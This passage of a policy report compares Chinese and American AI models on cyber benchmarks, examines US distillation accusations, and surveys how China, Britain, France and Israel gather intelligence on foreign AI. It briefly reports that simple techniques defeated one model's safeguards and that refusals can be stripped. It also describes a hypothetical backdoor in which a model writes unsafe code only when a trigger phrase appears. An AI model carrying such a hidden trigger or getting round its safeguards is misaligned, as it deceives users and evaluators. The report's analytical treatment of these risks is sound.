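They used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards an exploit, or working attack, for each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which attackers can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

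The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which the testers think would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because this one had no defenders and its designers had deliberately included a route through it.

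UK AISI and CAISI warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was unusually uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on the same benchmark, rather than 24. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore reflect only how the test was set up.

Newer assessments show Chinese models improving quickly at cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model on September 17. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who wrote the paper and work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as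 capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is about four months, or five if measured to the release of the weights. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

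### Objections to CAISI's tests

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench question by question, and CAISI belongs to a department that wants American AI to win. Publishing the questions would let others check them but would soon ruin the test, since developers could train on them. ARC-AGI-2 offers some independent support, because an outside foundation wrote it and V4 Pro lagged there by a similar amount. CAISI could also let a trusted outsider, perhaps a foreign institute, run PortBench under supervision.

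CAISI's private test questions are also better protected from Chinese developers than from American ones. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions pass through computers it does not control. A company that kept them could give its next model an unfair advantage. Contracts may well forbid this, and there is no sign that it has happened, but only American models could benefit if it did.

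CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, which answers the charge that it picked tests that Chinese models failed but doesn't show that the list was good. Someone who cares mainly about scientific research could reasonably give little weight to capture-the-flag problems, and would then find V4 Pro much closer to the frontier. DeepSeek had at least as strong a motive as CAISI to choose flattering tests, and it could see its results before deciding which to publish.

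Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and limits on text. That affects every model, but perhaps not equally. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute's staff made no special effort to optimise them. A Chinese military unit that depended on one model would have good reason to optimise it.

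In the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tests, CAISI used American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to find out which country's engineers are ahead, but it exaggerates the gap in what the public can do with each model, because the American companies' ordinary customers get the safeguards too. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit tasks.

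CAISI's first evaluation, in 2025, found DeepSeek more expensive than an American equivalent, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. CAISI then compared the cost of tasks that both models had solved.

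UK AISI found a much larger price difference than CAISI, which had found V4 Pro modestly cheaper than its American rival. V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 had similar results on UK AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, but V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's comparison suits a customer who wants the cheapest adequate model, and UK AISI's suits a defender who wants to know how much the price of a certain kind of attack has fallen. Both used advertised prices, which may be higher or lower than the cost of running the models.

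### Other measures of the gap

UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on its simulated networks. It concluded that the two models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI combines cybersecurity benchmarks in its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

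| Model | Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
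| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All its benchmarks | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

Both British measures of V4 Pro came from the same UK AISI study, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose one model succeeds at 99 percent of single steps and another at 95 percent, so they look almost equal on short tasks. In an attack that needs 32 successful steps in a row, with no retries, the first model finishes 72 percent of the time and the second 19 percent. Small weaknesses add up over long tasks, which usually makes the gap look wider. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it had few networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

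The British institute and Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are currently nearly the same because the best open-weight models are Chinese. They would differ more if an American company published the weights of a frontier model, or if Moonshot kept its next model closed.

Some claims of a narrow gap measure it by performance rather than time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A few percent can be trivial or large, depending on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scores 96 percent and V4 Pro scores 90, which means V4 Pro gets two and a half times as many questions wrong. A 3 percent difference in scores and a lag of eight months could both accurately describe the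 same two models.

Outside analysts' estimates mostly fall within the same range. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind, and at least four, and thought its benchmark results probably overstated its ability. The think tank CNAS gave a range of 3 to 12 months in *Red Lines* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese laboratories. For policy, an estimate of roughly four to eight months for released models is about as precise as this evidence allows.

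CNAS also wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. A fast assessment would help companies deciding whether to install a model, and testers can try known jailbreaks and hijacking attacks quickly. But the Kimi K3 assessment took a week and still produced a very uncertain estimate of overall ability. A three-day deadline makes sense for security warnings, and the estimate of the gap can follow.

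### Beyond the reach of testing

CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with the frontier covered only publicly released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones. If American companies hold back finished models for months while Chinese companies release theirs at once, the American lead is larger than CAISI measured. The lead is smaller than measured if a Chinese laboratory releases its second-best model and keeps the best for itself or the state.

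Military versions are similarly hard to assess. A military can take an open-weight model, train it on secret data, connect it to weapons or intelligence systems and remove its refusals. CAISI tested no version with the refusals removed, and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A test of GLM-5.2 therefore shows a military's possible starting point but little about what it has built. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) included an annex on Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Another annex is classified.

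Testers can also miss behaviour in a model they have. A developer could train a model to write safe code except when a particular phrase appears, and a tester who never typed it would see nothing wrong. The committee warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but they can't yet rule out a hidden trigger in a model of this size.

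Intentions are harder to establish. CAISI measured how much more often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party positions in Chinese than in English. The figures do not show whether officials demanded this, whether Moonshot filtered its data out of caution, or whether the model learned it from censored Chinese text. The House committee believes that China promotes open-weight models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on them. An analyst would need government plans, company records and people who took part in the discussions to check this.

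## How China, Britain and other states recruit and collect

China's government, unlike America's, can call on any company or citizen to help with intelligence work, and it publishes little about how often it does so. But its laws and many of its military researchers' papers are public, and American prosecutors and agencies have described technology they believe Chinese companies took. Britain and France publish their surveillance laws in detail, but they reveal almost as little as China about what they have learned from spying on foreign laboratories.

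### What Chinese law requires

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017 and amended it in 2018. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law" and keep its secrets. Article 10 lets intelligence agencies use whatever means they need at home and abroad, and Article 14 lets them ask organisations and citizens for help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in more serious cases. Agencies need approval for "technical reconnaissance", such as wiretapping, but the law gives no role to a court.

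American officials often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law as evidence that a Chinese company must spy if asked. But Article 8 requires agencies to respect people's rights, and it is unclear whether a company could refuse an improper request, or whether it would have to hand over data held by a foreign subsidiary. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, argued in 2024 that the wording matters little, because the Communist Party could put pressure on a company with or without the law. If he is right, an analyst can learn almost nothing from the law about whether a particular laboratory is helping the state.

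### The institutes that read foreign science

China has collected foreign research openly and systematically since the 1950s. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, belongs to the science ministry, and provinces, industries and the military have similar institutes. Their staff gather foreign papers, patents and conference proceedings, translate and summarise them, and send the results to Chinese researchers and officials. The Chinese word for what they produce, *qingbao*, can mean "information" or "intelligence".

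In 1991 two specialists at the military's institute, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published a textbook on collecting defence science. They estimated that open sources could meet at least 80 percent of the need, with secret methods covering the rest. In 2021 William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the modern system and urged the United States to build its own national centre for analysing foreign science.

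The American intelligence community serves the government, but these institutes also serve laboratories and companies. Chinese engineers can therefore use what the state collects, whereas American rules would forbid passing an intercepted trade secret to an American engineer. Frontier American companies publish much less about their training methods than they did in 2017, so the institutes probably learn less from papers. That makes employees with inside knowledge more valuable as sources, along with the answers that American models give to anyone with an account.

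### Specialists, the military and limits on travel

The Chinese state can use the skills of engineers it doesn't employ. Under military-civil fusion, a policy that Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, companies and universities share research, staff and equipment with the armed forces. The government's 2017 AI plan applied the policy to AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also opened many of its civilian posts to public recruitment in 2018, through a national examination.

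It is hard to know how well this works, because a company ordered to cooperate may not send its best people. The United States treats the links as a security threat and lists Chinese research institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. When the defence department updated the list in July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of weaponising scientific cooperation.

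Researchers linked to the PLA have published some of what they do with foreign AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, members of a military intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used an Anthropic model to create training data for monitoring social media.

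These papers are good evidence that military researchers value American models, but weaker evidence of what Chinese forces have in service. GPT-3.5 was already several models out of date when the unit published its paper in 2025. Some of the other examples concern distillation in general. For instance, researchers at a PLA university shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which does not require an American model.

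China's Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to attract experts from overseas, offering scientists money, posts and laboratories. Officials stopped publicising it after American investigators began to scrutinise its members in 2018. Its reported successor, Qiming, has offered recruits signing bonuses of three to five million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $700,000. Joining such a programme is not a crime in itself, but it gives American counterintelligence officers a reason to look more closely at a recruit, especially one who has hidden it from an employer.

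China also tries to keep the experts it has. A 2023 revision of its counter-espionage law lets the security ministry stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they could endanger national security while abroad. In early 2025 news organisations, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign intelligence officers to approach Chinese experts, which is much safer at a conference in Singapore than in Hangzhou. They also cut researchers in China off from foreign colleagues, and may persuade some Chinese researchers already abroad not to return.

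### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, carried out the best-documented theft of AI technology from an American company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer to train models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

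In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and set aside all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

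Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads, so the application is poor evidence of what he intended when he made them.

Ding could have received up to ten years in prison for each remaining count, but on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus one day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined, though reports differ on the amount. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer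 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

With the acquittal, the Justice Department's "first-ever conviction" for AI-related economic espionage, which officials had presented as proof of a Chinese threat, had lasted less than seven months. China may still have gained from the theft, because a prosecutor has to prove the thief's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, while an intelligence analyst can report that a theft probably helped the Chinese state.

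Other cases are less clearly about frontier AI or China. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing a trade secret from the company's self-driving car project before leaving for a Chinese carmaker. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He has pleaded not guilty. A competitor or an investor might also have wanted the recordings, so an investigator would have to identify the intended recipient before treating the case as foreign espionage.

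### Six companies and millions of questions

Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, requires access to the stronger model but no insider. The most useful outputs often include both the answer and the reasoning behind it. A developer that owns both models can also train the weaker one on the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to each possible next word, which teaches it more per question, but outside customers usually get only the text.

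In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies wrote that the companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness", which suggests that officials in Beijing knew about the extraction but not that they ordered it.

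American developers restrict use from China, so the companies bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from, the agencies said. They said teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money, and software automatically switched to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot had already denied using distillation to build that model.

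The advisory describes methods in detail, but some of its dates don't fit. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek released R1 that January. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have meant later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. Part of the complaint against MiniMax is that its staff wrote software with Claude Code, which is not distillation. These mistakes and loose examples don't refute the main accusation, but readers can't check it because the agencies published no account records or samples.

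American companies had already made similar accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that Anthropic counted more than 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and more than 13 million by MiniMax. In April the White House science office concluded in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to CNAS (2026).

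### China's answer and the terms of service

China's government has denied the accusations and defended distillation. In July, the Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones to be copies, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The day after the advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

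The point about timing is partly right, because a company can't distil a model before it has access to it. But a developer can add a rival's answers in the last weeks of training, so a short interval limits how much it could have copied but doesn't rule out copying. The complaint of double standards is weaker, because Chinese companies publish their models' weights, often under licences that let others build on them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models without permission.

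It is less clear whether breaking those terms is theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and OpenAI's terms generally give customers ownership of the answers they receive but restrict how they can use them. A company that ignores those restrictions has breached a contract, and the usual remedy is to close its account or sue. Using false identities to get around a ban could be fraud. The Commerce Ministry calls broad geographic restrictions unfair terms that dominant companies impose on users, and suspects that American agencies are using national security to enforce them. It has a point about the agencies, which are helping private companies enforce their own rules, but customers who dislike the rules can use another model.

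The two governments discussed the dispute in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters story.

### How much distillation explains

The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but don't measure its effect on their models.

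The volume of data is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Anthropic's two larger counts add up to about 16 million exchanges. If each contained 3,000 tokens, an invented but plausible average, the total would be about 50 billion tokens, or a quarter of one percent of a 20-trillion-token training set. But developers use much of this kind of data late in training, when a small number of good examples can change how a model reasons. According to AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

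In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that distillation, or training on answers from frontier models, is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason before it improves by trial and error. But he thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access to those models would not slow progress much. Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's recorded use of Anthropic's service was too small to matter for DeepSeek's next model and was probably the work of one small team, while Moonshot and MiniMax had used the service much more broadly.

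The strongest evidence that Chinese companies are getting outside help is that their best models are only months behind American ones despite a shortage of compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation could partly explain the small gap, but so could better training methods, good engineers, rented foreign chips and tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities. The sources cited here disagree about the cause, and all have reasons to prefer their own explanation. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, credits improved algorithms and a strategy of following fast. His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, one of the six accused companies. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was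 the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The best test of the agencies' view would be to cut off distillation. If American companies blocked nearly all of it and Chinese models fell further behind, the agencies' view would be much more credible. But Washington also tightened its limits on chips in November 2026, so either change could explain a wider gap. Chinese developers may also be able to switch to other teacher models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude and GPT as teachers. Most of those models are Chinese, and nobody can cut off a developer that runs one on its own computers.

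Distillation has probably saved several Chinese companies time and money, especially on coding and reasoning, but nobody has yet shown publicly that it explains most of their progress. An analyst who assumes it does could badly underestimate what those companies would achieve without it.

### How agencies warn companies

American agencies can warn an AI company about foreign spies in two main ways. They can publish an advisory marked so that anyone may share it, as they did in September, or contact the company privately, usually through the FBI. If the warning comes from secret intelligence, the agency that collected it first writes a version that leaves out how it got the information. An intercepted message about a planned theft might become a list of suspicious network addresses, which the company's security staff can use without a clearance.

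This protects sources, but it can remove the details the company most needs. An engineer can't do much if she learns only that "a foreign actor" is interested in her company. If she learns which colleague the actor has approached, she might also work out who told the FBI. Agencies have a formal duty to warn people of threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but that duty doesn't cover stolen model weights, so officials can put protecting a source ahead of protecting a company's secrets.

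Much of the best evidence of distillation comes from the companies. They can see the accounts and the questions, while agencies may know who runs a reseller or what a Chinese manager said about it. The three agencies advised companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose traffic looks like a whole business's. The agencies also wanted developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over five services may look harmless on each. According to Fudan University, Trump's AI Action Plan had already called for a centre where AI companies could share such warnings, partly to stop distillation.

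The other suggestion was to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. This could spoil a training set without alerting the people collecting it. But the detection methods will sometimes flag an honest customer, who might then receive a worse answer about a medicine or a bridge without knowing why. Blocking a suspicious account is safer for customers, although it alerts the distiller, who can then open another.

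The advisory came almost two years after the first campaigns it describes and more than six months after Anthropic's public accusation. The companies it was meant to protect had probably already heard most of it, privately or from each other. It was more useful to smaller developers and cloud providers. It was also useful as a public accusation against China, a few weeks before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance.

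### Britain

Britain's best-known group of AI testers, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the science and technology department, not the intelligence agencies. It has hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and universities. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The top package combined a salary of £68,770 with a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, which falls outside the normal civil service grade. The total, roughly $190,000, is close to the ordinary American pay ceiling of $197,200, but the allowance lets the institute pay that much to a specialist who doesn't manage anyone.

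The institute can also recruit more widely than a spy agency. Civil service rules allow departments to employ Irish and Commonwealth citizens, such as Canadians and Indians, who have the right to work in Britain. GCHQ, which intercepts communications and protects British networks, requires British citizenship and the highest level of vetting for most jobs, but it can offer work on secret material. The two organisations share some expertise through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government started in 2024 with £8.2 million and partners including universities.

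Two laws govern most of GCHQ's collection. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets it work for national security, the prevention of serious crime, and Britain's economic well-being in relation to the actions or intentions of people abroad. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets the rules for interception and hacking. Under its "double lock", a minister must issue the warrant and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. Under the 2016 act, economic well-being can justify interception only if it is also relevant to national security. This is narrower than the 1994 wording, but it is not the same as the American ban on collecting trade secrets to give companies an advantage.

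GCHQ can obtain a bulk warrant to intercept large volumes of communications that people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man) send or receive. Its analysts can then search for the messages of an engineer in Beijing if the search fits the warrant's approved purposes. If she moves to London, they need a separate targeted warrant before selecting the content of her messages from the bulk collection. An American agency would also have to check whether she had a green card. The British rules apply regardless of nationality, so a British engineer working in Beijing has less protection from GCHQ than an American engineer there has from the NSA.

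Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act in 2024 to make it easier for agencies to keep large sets of personal data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as public records. The change could help agencies train AI systems and track foreign researchers through open sources. Whether GCHQ tracks researchers this way is secret. Almost all public evidence of British work on foreign AI comes from UK AISI, including its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI.

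### France and Israel

France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. It mostly builds AI for French forces and has a site next to the École polytechnique, a leading engineering school run by the defence ministry. French ministries can hire digital specialists on contracts, using a government pay scale separate from the grades of career civil servants. INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI that the government set up in 2025, brings together existing bodies instead of hiring a large staff of its own.

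French law is unusually explicit in allowing economic intelligence. The internal security code lists the purposes for which agencies may use secret techniques, and one is to defend or promote France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests". A French agency could therefore justify collecting on an American AI company, as well as a Chinese one, without claiming a military threat, though how much this happens is unknown. The prime minister authorises interception, and an independent commission reviews it.

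Israel recruits technical staff through conscription. The army tests teenagers before they enlist and sends some of the most able to Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, or to Talpiot, a programme that combines a science degree with years of military research. Recruits arrive at about 18 with aptitude but no experience of training frontier models. Many gain that experience later at companies, while remaining reservists. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Unit 8200 called up reservists from technology companies, some of whom reportedly helped it build a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. Israel has a public law governing its domestic security service but no comparable law for Unit 8200's interception abroad, and it publishes almost nothing about gathering intelligence on foreign AI.

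### What differs

| State | Main route for AI specialists | Who approves interception of a laboratory abroad | Economic purposes in public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Special hiring and pay rules, loans from outside | The agency itself, or a court once a year under section 702 | No collecting trade secrets for companies' advantage |
| China | Companies, universities and civilian military posts | Officials, with no role for a court | Pledge in 2015 not to hack for commercial gain |
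| Britain | Technical allowances at UK AISI, permanent posts at GCHQ | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Allowed if relevant to national security |
| France | Contracts with ministries | The prime minister | Allowed for major national interests |
| Israel | Conscription and reserve duty | No detailed public statute | No detailed public rule |

Conscription gives Israel a list of technologists who already have security clearances and whose employers must release them. American agencies have been trying to create a similar list with their AI reserve. Israel's system works because most of the country accepts military service and because the army recruits these people before companies do. China's constitution also makes service a duty, but the PLA fills its ranks mainly with volunteers. Britain and the United States are unlikely to start conscripting software engineers, but both could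 reach people early by giving security clearances to promising students before they join a company.

All these governments can make companies help them, but they differ in how a company can contest the demand. An American provider can challenge a section 702 directive in a special court. In 2025 Apple challenged a secret British order for access to encrypted data. Newspapers revealed the order and the challenge, and a tribunal then refused to keep the basic details of the case secret. No Chinese AI company is known to have fought an intelligence request in open court. The Chinese government may therefore get help faster, but foreign customers and governments have more reason to suspect every Chinese company, including those that have never received a request.

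Pay matters less where the state can use people it doesn't employ. A Chinese engineer can keep her company salary while working on a military project, and a talent programme can give her a bonus larger than a year's salary at most American agencies. Britain's allowance is the easiest of these methods for the United States to copy, because it pays for a scarce skill without requiring the specialist to move into management or the government to set up a new agency.

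Secrecy makes it impossible to rank the states by how much they know about each other's AI. The United States looks the most active partly because it publishes orders, budgets and court rulings. China's open-source intelligence institutes may have given it a better picture of American research than the CIA has of Chinese research, or officials may not read the institutes' reports.

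## How hiring and intelligence efforts are evaluated

Even with access to classified information, a government may not know whether its AI specialists and its intelligence on foreign AI are useful. Evaluators can measure activity, output or effect. Activity means that a programme exists, for example that an agency has opened a recruitment website or a president has signed an order. Output is what the programme produces, such as engineers who have started work or finished reports. Effect is the difference those people and reports make, such as an official setting a better limit on chip exports than she otherwise would have. Effect matters most but is by far the hardest to measure, so published evaluations mostly cover activity and output.

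### The AI Action Plan after a year

For *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, looked for public evidence of progress on each of the 103 recommendations in the Trump administration's plan as of August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
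| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The administration had made progress on most of the plan and finished 7 percent of it. "Completed" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because it refers to a public administrative output. The centre mostly found guidance, requests for information, task forces and similar products. It found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, improved their purchasing or brought new infrastructure into use.

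The audit is a poor guide to whether agencies are gathering intelligence on foreign laboratories, because it would class a recommendation as unverifiable even if agencies had carried it out perfectly in secret. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are easier to judge. The centre treats the published assessments as proof that testing has become a regular function, but they show only output. To judge the tests' effect, it looked for a public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure, and found none. The centre suggests that the AI industry's own confusion about benchmarks may explain the lack of a record, but it may also be that nobody requires agencies to report how they use the results. The centre wants Congress to demand a regular public report on all 103 recommendations.

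### Hiring figures

Agencies usually judge their hiring by how long it takes, how many people accept offers, how many stay and how long recruits wait for clearances. All these figures depend on when counting starts and stops.

Different parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) start counting hiring time at different points, according to FEDagent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff*. If an agency advertises a job on March 1, receives the winning application on March 29 and the new engineer starts on July 1, an office that counts from the advertisement records 122 days, and one that counts from the application records 94. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) allows different starting points, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised DHS for not disclosing that it used them. An agency can also lower its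 average by filling easy jobs and leaving hard ones open. A personnel office that hired 20 web designers in 60 days each and gave up looking for a chip expert would report an average of 60 days.

GAO's inspector general found that the agency took slightly longer than its own targets to fill information technology jobs in fiscal 2024, and missed OPM's targets by more, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* (2026).

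A high retention rate is good only if the agency keeps the people it needs. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent more than $138 million on extra pay to keep cybersecurity specialists from leaving. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found the rules for this pay too broad and that some of the money went to employees who did not qualify. CISA's retention rate would have been the same whether the money kept a malware analyst or someone in an unrelated job.

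Clearances can hold up recruits who have already accepted a job. In September 2026, about 250 people were waiting for clearance to join CISA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That is about a tenth of the agency's staff, which MeriTalk put at 2,389, down from about 3,300 in January 2025. In June the homeland security secretary promised to rebuild the agency over roughly 12 months once it had a new director, while the president's budget proposed cutting almost 900 more posts. An evaluator would first have to find out which of these plans CISA was following.

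The Senate Intelligence Committee says clearances for new recruits have become faster. But it shares a concern GAO raised in a December 2025 report, that the DNI's office does not properly check the clearance data it gets from agencies. If those data are unreliable, the improvement is uncertain. The committee also wants yearly counts of interim clearances, going back to 2017.

### The homeland security department's cyber talent system

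DHS has used special hiring and pay rules for long enough that evaluators can judge what they achieve. Its Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which Congress authorised in 2014 and the department launched in November 2021, lets DHS set aside several of the usual rules on competition and pay.

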